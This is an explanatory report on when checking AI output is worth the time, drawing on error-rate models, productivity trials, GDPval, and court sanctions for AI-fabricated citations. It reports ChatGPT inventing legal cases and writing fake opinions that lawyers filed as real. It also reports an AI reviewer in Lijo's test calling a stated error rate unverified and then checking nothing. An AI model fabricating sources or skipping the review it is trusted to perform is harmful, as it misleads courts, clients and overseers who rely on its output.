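Making errors easier to find reduces the number that escape. If good sources or a clear layout halved $k$ to 2.5 minutes, the best check at a 10% error rate would take 7.9 minutes, and only 0.42% of drafts would go out with an error. Higher stakes also lower the threshold error rate above which checking is worthwhile. If an escaped error wasted only an hour, the threshold would be exactly 10%, so a draft with a 10% chance of an error would not be worth checking.

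The constant 0.85% assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, that the checker raises no false alarms, and that the checker decides on a time in advance and uses all of it. When Lijo let the checker stop at the first error found, 0.60% of drafts went out wrong at a 30% error rate and 0.84% at a 2% error rate, so slightly more errors got through with the better model. With other assumptions about how the chance of finding an error changes over time, the share was no longer constant and the logarithmic rule failed.

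The formula also describes a search that is never quite complete, but some checks can be completed. The man with the $12,000 loan can enter it into a bank's calculator in about two minutes and catch any mistake in the monthly payment. He only has to decide whether to do it. With the same repair and error costs as above, the check is worth doing whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.34%.

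The assumption most likely to fail is that $k$ stays the same as models improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 language models check the answers of 15 others, and the errors of stronger models were harder to catch. Strong models stayed consistent with an early mistake, while weak ones often contradicted themselves. Suppose a new model halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but its errors take ten minutes to find instead of five. The threshold doubles to 1.7%, so twice as many drafts go out wrong, and the expected total rises from 18.3 to 21.3 minutes, leaving the user worse off than with the old model. People may also miss more errors when errors are rare. Lijo cites work by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) showing that people often miss rare items in visual searches.

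### What it costs to trust a model too much

To use the formula, the checker needs to know the error rate. Suppose it is 10% but the checker believes it is 1%. The best check for a 1% error rate takes 0.8 minutes and catches about 15% of the errors, so 8.5% of drafts go out wrong. This checker spends about 1 minute per draft on checking and repairs, while a colleague who knows the true rate spends about 13. With the time lost to escaped errors included, the totals are 51.8 minutes for the checker and 18.3 for the colleague, so underestimating the error rate adds 33.5 minutes per draft.

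In general, someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of $m$ loses

$$k\,(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

minutes per draft, provided that both the true rate and the believed rate are above the threshold. Overestimating it is cheaper. A person who expects an error in every draft, when only 10% have one, checks for 23.9 minutes and loses 7. Lijo concludes that anyone who has to be wrong about a model should be wrong in the cautious direction. That advice holds only when errors are expensive. If an escaped error costs an hour, the trusting person is right not to check, and the cautious one still wastes 7 minutes per draft.

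Users need to check many drafts before they can justify skipping the check. If a model's error rate were 0.85%, the chance of $n$ correct drafts in a row would be $(1 - 0.0085)^n$, which falls to 5% at $n = 352$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below this threshold, a user therefore needs to check 352 drafts of the same kind carefully and find no errors. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass that test only about 17% of the time. Few people will do this much checking for their own questions, and they would arguably have to start again with each new model.

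### What a reliable signal is worth

So far, the checker has had no way to tell which drafts are more likely to contain errors. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of which contain an error. A confidence signal marks 800 drafts as safe, of which 4 are wrong, and 200 as doubtful, of which 96 are wrong.

The safe pile has an error rate of 0.5%, which is below the threshold, so it isn't worth checking. The doubtful pile has an error rate of 48%, and each draft in it is worth checking for 20.2 minutes. This takes about 4,040 minutes, compared with 12,340 for checking all 1,000 drafts equally. It also misses fewer errors, about 6 (4 in the safe pile and about 2 in the doubtful pile) instead of 8 or 9.

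Suppose the signal is overconfident. It still marks 800 drafts as safe, but 40 of them are wrong, and the other 60 errors are among the drafts it marks as doubtful. A user who believes the original figures spends the same 4,040 minutes and misses 41 errors.

| Approach | Checking time | Errors that escape | Total with repairs and later costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every draft equally | 12,340 min | 8.5 | 18,340 min |
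| Use the accurate signal | 4,040 min | 5.7 | 8,400 min |
| Believe the overconfident signal | 4,040 min | 41.1 | 29,260 min |
| Use the overconfident signal, knowing its true error rates | 10,670 min | 8.5 | 16,670 min |

The user can't tell the second row from the third while working, because checking takes the same time in both and the drafts marked safe go out unread. The signal does more harm than good once more than about 21 of the 800 drafts marked safe are wrong.

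The last row shows that the overconfident signal still contains useful information. Its safe pile has an error rate of 5% and its doubtful pile 30%, so someone who knew those rates would spend 8.9 minutes checking each draft in the safe pile and 17.8 minutes on each in the doubtful pile. The signal causes harm because its poor calibration leads the user to skip checking the safe pile.

The accurate signal has an AUC of 0.92, which is also better than most real signals. The overconfident signal has an AUC of 0.72 and reduces the total by only 9%, even when its true error rates are known.

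### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the predictions on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked one-page briefs that gave nine figures from three companies' financial filings, and some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours lost. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worth doing when more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

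When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all of the brief's nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four, and at 10% or above it always checked everything. A full check caught every planted error, so this experiment couldn't show whether the share of escaped errors stays constant when checks are incomplete.

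Lijo then set the error rate to 30% but told the reviewer it was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when it knew the true rate. Based on the times given in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewer still corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, but it looked up fewer lines. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

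Review can also waste time and money. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. Having Haiku write the briefs and Sonnet review them cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone, took 3.2 times as long and corrected nothing. The 140 clean briefs put Haiku's error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, which is under the 4.5% at which a full check would be worth its cost. This result applies only to simple briefs with a known answer, and establishing it required checking all 140.

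### When the employer pays for the worker's errors

Lijo's formula includes every later loss from an error, whoever bears it, but a worker may count only their own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful. If a missed error takes ten hours of the employer's time but only one of the worker's, the worker's threshold is 10%, so a worker whose model is wrong 10% of the time does no checking.

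*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the choice of whether to delegate at all. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI without checking the result, or give it to an AI and check the result with more or less effort. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The worker chooses the option that best balances success and effort, and the employer bears the consequences.

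In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the worker's effort. Handing the task over unchecked lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4 points. The worker is better off handing it over if doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 points of effort. The table shows five cases calculated from the paper's formulas. The second column shows the share of the AI's errors each worker would catch with maximum effort.

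| Effort by hand | Errors caught at full effort | Worker's best choice | Task success | Change for worker | Change for employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 17% | Do it by hand | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.45 | 17% | Delegate unchecked | 65% | +0.05 | −2.17 |
| 1.45 | 62% | Delegate and check | 80% | +1.03 | +1.31 |
| 1.00 | 41% | Do it by hand | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 42% | Delegate and check | 74% | +0.02 | −0.15 |

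The first two workers are almost identical, but one does everything by hand and the other delegates everything unread. Delegating half the tasks would give a result exactly halfway between the two, so even a slight advantage for one option makes it the better choice for every task. The second worker gains 0.05 points by delegating instead of working by hand, and the employer loses 2.17.

The last two workers differ only slightly in checking skill, but the less skilled one never uses AI, while the more skilled one always uses it and checks with three quarters of the maximum effort. This leaves the employer a little worse off. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual. For a worker whose effort by hand is 1.45, checking becomes worthwhile once full effort would catch about 24% of errors, and the best amount of effort then grows from zero as skill improves.

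A better AI can leave the employer worse off for the same reason. A worker who checks poorly and needs 1.2 points of effort to do the task by hand will do it alone if the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses the worker only 0.7 points through lower success, so the worker delegates everything without checking. Task success then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer loses 0.94 points.

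This problem can arise even when the worker is careful and judges the AI accurately, although overestimating the AI makes it worse. It requires an AI that is less reliable than the worker. Under the same assumptions, delegating can't hurt the employer once the AI succeeds at least as often as the worker and costs no more to run. The result therefore applies mainly to skilled people using a tool that is worse than they are, not to non-experts who would do worse alone.

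Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so they don't show how common such losses are. They also fitted the formulas to one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician working alone matched the experts on all 14 findings in 17 of 38 cases, compared with 14 cases for the AI alone and 15 for the clinician using the AI. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. These results seem to fit the theory, but the two-case difference between the clinician working alone and with the AI could easily be chance.

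If employers can observe checking, they can respond by paying for it directly. Huang and colleagues try a reward worth a fifth of the cost of checking. For workers whose effort by hand is 1.45, checking then becomes worthwhile if they would catch about 20% of errors, down from 24%, so the worker who would catch 17% still wouldn't check. In their conference slides, they list learning, loss of skill and work in teams as topics for future research.

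### If output grows faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) In their theory, the cost of having a machine do a task falls steadily as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify it is

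$$c_H = w \times \frac{T}{S}$$

where $w$ is the checker's wage, $T$ is how long the truth takes to come out, and $S$ is the checker's experience. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show. Experienced people can judge sooner, but they may charge more than the time they save. If a checker with twice the experience earns three times as much, verification costs 50% more.

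AI can do a growing range of tasks that people can't afford to verify. Firms still have a reason to use AI on these tasks because they collect the gains and bear only part of the harm. The supply of checkers may also shrink, since people learn to judge work by doing it, and AI takes over the junior jobs where they would have learned. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* cites research that found employment fell about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That fits the argument but doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

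*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of checking falling behind output. If software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, 60% of the work gets checked. If output doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, the share checked falls to 40%.

The conclusion that verification falls behind follows largely from the formulas Catalini and colleagues chose, which include computing power in the cost of doing a task but not in the basic cost of verifying it. In *Import AI 447*, Clark (2026) liked many of the ideas but wondered whether the economic theory was partly "theory slop", included more for show than to support the argument.

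The theory also treats the cost of verifying a task as independent of how often the machine gets it wrong. In Lijo's model, however, the time worth spending on a check falls with the error rate and eventually reaches zero. If a firm produced ten times as many drafts with an error rate of 1% instead of 10%, it would need only 8.3 minutes of checking for every 12.3 it needed before. But ten times as many errors would escape, because errors would still go unnoticed in 0.85% of drafts. The firm would also have to know that the error rate had fallen, which would require 352 audited drafts. If it takes years to learn whether a draft was right, the firm can't collect that many in time to use the result.

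Some work is easy to verify even if it was hard to produce. Catalini and colleagues accept this and give mathematical proofs and protein structures as examples. They also expect secure records of how an AI produced its output to make some checks easier.

The most serious objection is that AI can do the checking too. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) predicts that organisations short of checkers will build chains of AI reviewers instead of training more people, and software companies have already started. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI turned to automatic review because models write more code than people can thoroughly inspect. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz said that a model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive.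 But positive reactions don't show how many errors the model misses, and Trębacz also named over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

Catalini and colleagues call AI verification an illusion when the model doing the work and the model checking it share blind spots. Some evidence supports this claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that using models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not remove their shared blind spot. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that even the combined reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors.

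Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses repeated checks by models with common weaknesses. Suppose every reviewer misses the same 20% of errors and independently has a 70% chance of catching each of the others. One reviewer misses 44% of all errors and three together miss 22%, but adding more can't reduce the share below 20%. If each reviewer still missed 44% but their misses were fully independent, three together would miss only 9%.

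An imperfect automatic check can still be worth having. In Lijo's model it has the same effect as a better AI, because it lowers the error rate before a person starts checking. If it removed 56.7% of errors from drafts with a 10% error rate, the best length for the human check would fall from 12.3 to 8.2 minutes. The share of drafts going out wrong would stay at 0.85% if the remaining errors were no harder to find. The automatic check would have to catch about 92% of errors to make the human check unnecessary, and someone would have to confirm that it did.

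Even if automatic checks were perfect, people would still have work to do. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, points out that somebody still has to specify what they want, and that they can know an output is wrong without knowing what the right one is. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that in fields such as medicine and law, a person who understands the content also has to take responsibility for using it.

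Automatic checks may leave fewer people who can catch errors themselves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) analyses an organisation that uses an automatic checker and decides how much to invest in its staff's ability to catch errors. When the checker improves, the organisation's expected costs fall, and under fairly general conditions it also invests less in its staff. If the checker later fails, the staff catch fewer errors than they would have if it had never improved.

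## Timed studies of work that includes review

Several research teams have timed people using AI on real tasks, including the time they spend reading, correcting and redoing its output. But most of these studies don't count the errors left in the finished work, so they can show whether AI saved the worker time, but not what problems those errors later caused for other people.

### A trial with experienced programmers

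In early 2025, the research group METR tested whether AI tools speed up programmers who already know their code well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

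The programmers listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each job. They completed 246 jobs in all. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer on jobs where they could use it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Economists outside the trial predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

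Checking took up part of the extra time. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In screen recordings of 44 jobs where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. If a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, 9% of the longer time is about 11 minutes, more than half of the 19 extra minutes. This comparison is rough, because the recordings cover a minority of the jobs and AI also reduced the share of time spent writing code.

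Rejected suggestions take time too. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and did the work by hand.

The programmers didn't have to use AI, so they could have avoided the slowdown by working without it. Becker and colleagues think the programmers kept using it partly because they wrongly believed it was helping. Some also said working with AI took less effort, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial.

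The results may not carry over to non-experts. These programmers could judge the AI's code, but they could also write good code quickly themselves, and some evidence suggested that AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One programmer thought AI had saved three hours of work with an unfamiliar tool, although the trial gives good reason to doubt such estimates.

### Why the same data give 19%, 24% or 34%

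Lijo re-analysed the trial's public data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on how one averages the jobs.

| What the figure measures | Adjusted for expected job length | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Average proportional change per job | +19% | +23% |
| Change in total hours | +24% | +34% |

The adjustment matters because the random draw allowed AI on slightly longer jobs. The programmers had expected those jobs to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The 34% figure includes this difference, so it overstates the effect of AI.

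The 19% and 24% figures differ because they use different types of average. Suppose two jobs would each take 60 minutes by hand, but with AI one takes 40 minutes and the other 100. Total time rises from 120 to 140 minutes, or 17%. The average proportional change (a geometric mean) is only about 5%, because it gives less weight to the slow job. In the trial, times varied more when AI was allowed, so the increase in total hours (24%) was larger than the average proportional change (19%). An employer who pays by the hour would care more about the 24%.

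The trial also had only 16 participants. With a statistical method suited to a sample that small, Lijo's interval for the 19% figure runs from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes no effect. The share of jobs on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%, and this range can't be narrowed down from the data because nobody did the same job both with and without AI.

### What happened with newer tools

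METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a whole programming job. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time on jobs when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new participants took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some jobs because they feared having to do them without AI. One avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Participants also found it hard to record their time when they did other work while an agent was running.

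The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reported holding back jobs that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools and programmers working on code they knew well, and is not good evidence that AI slows programmers down in late 2026. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the time the study's programmers thought they had saved and the time they actually saved may be more lasting. It also comes from only 16 people, but newer tools don't obviously make it easier to guess how long a job would have taken without them.

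Saving one programmer time may also create more work for someone else. In the first trial, another programmer usually reviewed each finished change, but the main result includes only the author's time. Authors spent an average of 14.9 minutes on fixes after review when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. More code would bring more bugs per developer, but it wouldn't by itself explain more incidents per change. The data aren't from a randomised comparison, so other changes at the companies could be responsible. *Vibe Coding* wrongly reports that METR's second experiment left the estimate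 for the original group essentially unchanged, so its summary of the Faros data deserves some caution.

### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on office work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked experienced professionals to write and complete the tasks (*GDPval*, 2025). Other experts then compared the models' work with the professionals' on 220 tasks, without being told which was which.

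Professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, while OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, or about 90 times less. Axios reported in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that leading models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people. This comparison covers only the time taken to produce the work, regardless of its quality.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how long the work would take if an expert reviewed each output and redid the unsatisfactory ones from scratch. Let $M$ be the model's time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time to do the task by hand, and $w$ the share of outputs that the expert accepts. The average time per task is

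$$T = M + R + (1-w)\,H$$

Review took 109 minutes on average, and the researchers put $w$ at 39% for GPT-5. The total is then

$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

Since 404/360 is 1.12, the expert works 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it.

The expert could instead ask the model to try again after each failure. If every attempt has the same 39% chance of success ($w$), the expert reviews $1/w$ attempts on average. The average time is $(M+R)/w = 113.5/0.39 = 291$ minutes, which makes the work 1.39 times as fast.

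The model saves time under either approach only if $w$ is greater than $(M+R)/H$, which is about 28%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o produced its work 327 times as fast as a professional, but experts accepted only 12.5% of it. Counting the time for review and redoing, the expert would work at 0.87 times the normal speed if the model made one attempt and 0.46 times if it made repeated attempts. GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models compared and the only one that would have slowed the expert down.

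If GPT-5's work were always acceptable, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes per task, for a speedup of 3.56 times. If the expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each task's output, even a perfect model that answered instantly would raise the speedup to only 3.7 times.

### The calculation with newer models

The top published score on GDPval has risen since GPT-5 to about 74%, counting ties with the professional as successes. The next table uses the same formula and assumes that the model still takes 4.5 minutes and review still takes 109 minutes.

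| Share of outputs accepted | Speedup, one attempt | Speedup, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| 74% (top published score) | 1.85 | 2.63 |
| 90% (hypothetical) | 2.63 | 3.20 |
| 100% (hypothetical) | 3.56 | 3.56 |

At 74%, review takes half of the expert's total time with one attempt, up from 30% with GPT-5. Further gains in quality therefore matter less unless review also gets faster.

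The figures for repeated attempts are probably too high if a model keeps failing the same tasks. Suppose it can do 74% of tasks and always fails the other 26%. A second attempt would add 113.5 minutes to each failed task, and the expert would still have to do it by hand, so the speedup would fall from 1.85 to 1.63. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a real expert would tell the model what to fix, which should make the next attempt better and quicker to review.

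The formula may also count too many outputs as needing to be redone. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that graders preferred to the professional's work. The paper's definition excludes ties, but the 39% probably includes them, since CoinGeek reports that GPT-5 won or drew 38.8% of comparisons. Even with ties included, the rate can exclude work that is worse than an experienced professional's but still usable.

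When other experts rated the outputs that had lost to the professional's work, they called only about 29% bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. If an expert redid only that 29%, GPT-5's speedup would be about 2.2 times instead of 1.12, although much of the accepted work would be worse than the professional's. Lijo makes no assumption about how long repairs take, so he puts the speedup from one attempt with GPT-5 anywhere between 1.12 and 3.56 times.

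### Would review still take 109 minutes?

The 109 minutes is the time graders took to judge a task for the first time, which included reading the request and any reference files, comparing at least two pieces of work and explaining their ranking. Someone who already knows the task and has only one draft to review could be faster. It also makes sense to spend less time on each check as models improve, at least if the remaining errors are no harder to find.

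But the graders only had to decide which piece of work was better, which they could do without finding every mistake. Checking each figure in seven hours' worth of work might take longer than 109 minutes. The next table shows how much the checking time matters for a model whose work is accepted 74% of the time.

| Review time | Speedup, one attempt | Speedup, repeated attempts | Limit for a perfect model |
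|---|---|---|---|
| 54.5 minutes | 2.46 | 5.07 | 6.85 |
| 109 minutes | 1.85 | 2.63 | 3.56 |
| 218 minutes | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.82 |

Doubling the review time removes most of the benefit of moving from GPT-5 to the newer model. If a test or a clear trail of sources halved the review time, the speedup would rise by about a third with one attempt and nearly double with repeated attempts.

The formula also leaves out the time needed to explain the task. GDPval's instructions were unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their length. Nor does the formula count the time people spend reviewing one another's work, as many offices do, and including that time would favour the model.

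The formula's largest omission is reviewer error. Graders agreed with each other on which work was better only 71% of the time. In the ICLR conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues list factual errors as a problem in 2.2% of GPT-5's outputs and 2.7% to 3.4% of those from three other models. These percentages come from the graders' written reasons for their choices, so they leave out any error that a grader missed or didn't mention, and they can't be used to estimate how many fluent errors would survive a review.

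### Consultants who were faster but more often wrong

A third experiment did compare finished work with a known answer. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group in 2023. Some worked without AI, some had OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well.

About half of the consultants developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe, an 18-part task that ranged from proposing ideas to writing a press release. The researchers had chosen it because GPT-4 did it well. Consultants with GPT-4 were 25% faster, completed 12% more parts and received higher marks for quality. Everyone had to stay until the time was up, so the 25% refers to how quickly they finished the first 17 parts, which took about 84 minutes without AI and 61 to 65 minutes with it.

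The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

| Group | Average time | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 min | 84.5% |
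| GPT-4 | 30.9 min | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and introduction | 26.2 min | 60.0% |

On average, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. The introduction seems to have lowered accuracy further, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. On the shoe task, the same introduction slightly improved the quality of the work.

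Graders who didn't know the right answer also scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, from 1 to 10. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without it. This puts them at about 7, while correct recommendations written without AI averaged 6.0. A manager who judged recommendations by how well argued they were would therefore tend to prefer a wrong one written with AI to a correct one written without it.

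The study shows that skilled people using GPT-4 can work faster and make more mistakes on a task within their own field. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment harms no client. Lijo points out that the published data can't be used to distinguish these explanations. The 19-point drop also doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in general, because the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, and newer models might solve it.

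### The break-even cost of an escaped error

When AI saves time but lets more errors through, whether it is worth using depends on what an error costs. Lijo calculates the cost at which the time saved and the damage from errors cancel out:

$$\text{break-even cost} = \frac{\text{minutes saved per task}}{\text{extra errors per task}}$$

AI saves time overall if fixing an error that review missed takes less time than the minutes saved per task divided by the errors added per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per 100 tasks, the break-even point is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, so using it makes sense if an error takes less than ten hours to deal with.

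In Lijo's example, two analysts use AI to write the same financial brief, which would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the original documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and approves it after 6 minutes without checking it. The second analyst is more productive if only time is counted, but the brief still contains two wrong figures. Skipping the check saved 28 minutes, so it saves time overall only if correcting the figures later takes less than 14 minutes each on average.

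For the consultants' brand task, the break-even cost is about the same in both GPT-4 groups:

| Group | Minutes saved | Extra wrong answers per task | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.8 | 0.139 | 49 min |
| GPT-4 and introduction | 11.5 | 0.245 | 47 min |

Doing the task again without AI takes about 38 minutes. Using GPT-4 would therefore save a little time overall if someone noticed every wrong recommendation immediately and only had to redo the analysis. But noticing errors also takes time, especially when the wrong recommendations are well argued. A company that spent months investing in the wrong brand would lose far more than 48 minutes.

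### What the other studies can't show

Of these cases, only the brand task has an error rate for the finished work both with and without AI. For the shoe task, the researchers measured quality on a scale of 1 to 10. Higher marks are a good sign, but they aren't a count of errors, and the brand task shows that a wrong answer can be well presented. We can't calculate a break-even cost for the shoe task, because the study found no loss to set against the time saved.

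METR's first trial didn't include a blind audit, in which someone checks the finished work without knowing whether AI helped to produce it. Becker and colleagues thought the code was about equally good with and without AI, and the projects had strict review standards. If AI added bugs that reviewers missed, it did more harm than the 19% slowdown suggests, though some of the extra time was useful if AI led programmers to write better tests. In METR's second experiment, some participants said the quality of their code and the amount of testing or documentation differed with and without AI.

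A slower tool can still be worth using if it prevents enough errors. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Lijo cites, doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning. Because the result was a score rather than an error rate, it can't be used to calculate how serious a mistake would have to be to justify the extra two minutes.

GDPval lacks a figure for how many errors remain after an expert reviews the model's work, compared with how many are in a professional's own work. If review left five extra errors per 100 tasks (an invented figure), the 44 minutes per task that GPT-5 saves with one attempt would be cancelled out if each extra error led to just under 15 hours of lost time. A model whose work is accepted 74% of the time would save about 185 minutes per task, which raises the break-even point to about 62 hours per extra error. If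 newer models' errors were harder to spot and review let through 20 extra errors per 100 tasks, the break-even point would fall back to about 15 hours, even though the expert would finish each task more than two hours sooner than with GPT-5.

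## When someone else pays for the unchecked error: court filings and office work

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a federal court in Manhattan, an airline asked the court to dismiss an injury claim. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyer Damien Charlotin's public database, Castel punished them for defending the cases as well as for failing to check them.

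ChatGPT saved the lawyers some research, but other people had to find the errors. New York judge Linda Kevins warned in a January 2026 ruling that such mistakes waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

Opponents may have to check twice. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, which Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the defendants told the court that a brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The other side's lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. It dropped the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

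### How many cases courts have found

Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was used.

Most cases involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries on 12 October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Of the lawyer cases, 18 date from 2023 and 2024 combined, 207 from 2025, and 361 from 2026 up to that date.

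The worldwide quarterly total has recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, but some of the decline may disappear as he adds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but lists only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must be earlier decisions.

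These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings rely on AI or how many fake citations go unnoticed. It can also be unclear whether AI was responsible. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief, but the lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part and couldn't explain where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a different tracker of AI incidents listed *Smith* anyway, with generative AI as the system involved.

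### Penalties and the duty to check

Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000, although some payments included legal fees as well as penalties. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), another appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

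Courts hold lawyers responsible for checking their filings, whatever tool they used. The Nebraska court said the duty applies with or without AI, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool for legal work, and the court warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real documents before answering. *Handling Hallucinations* also describes a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and the citations are accurate.

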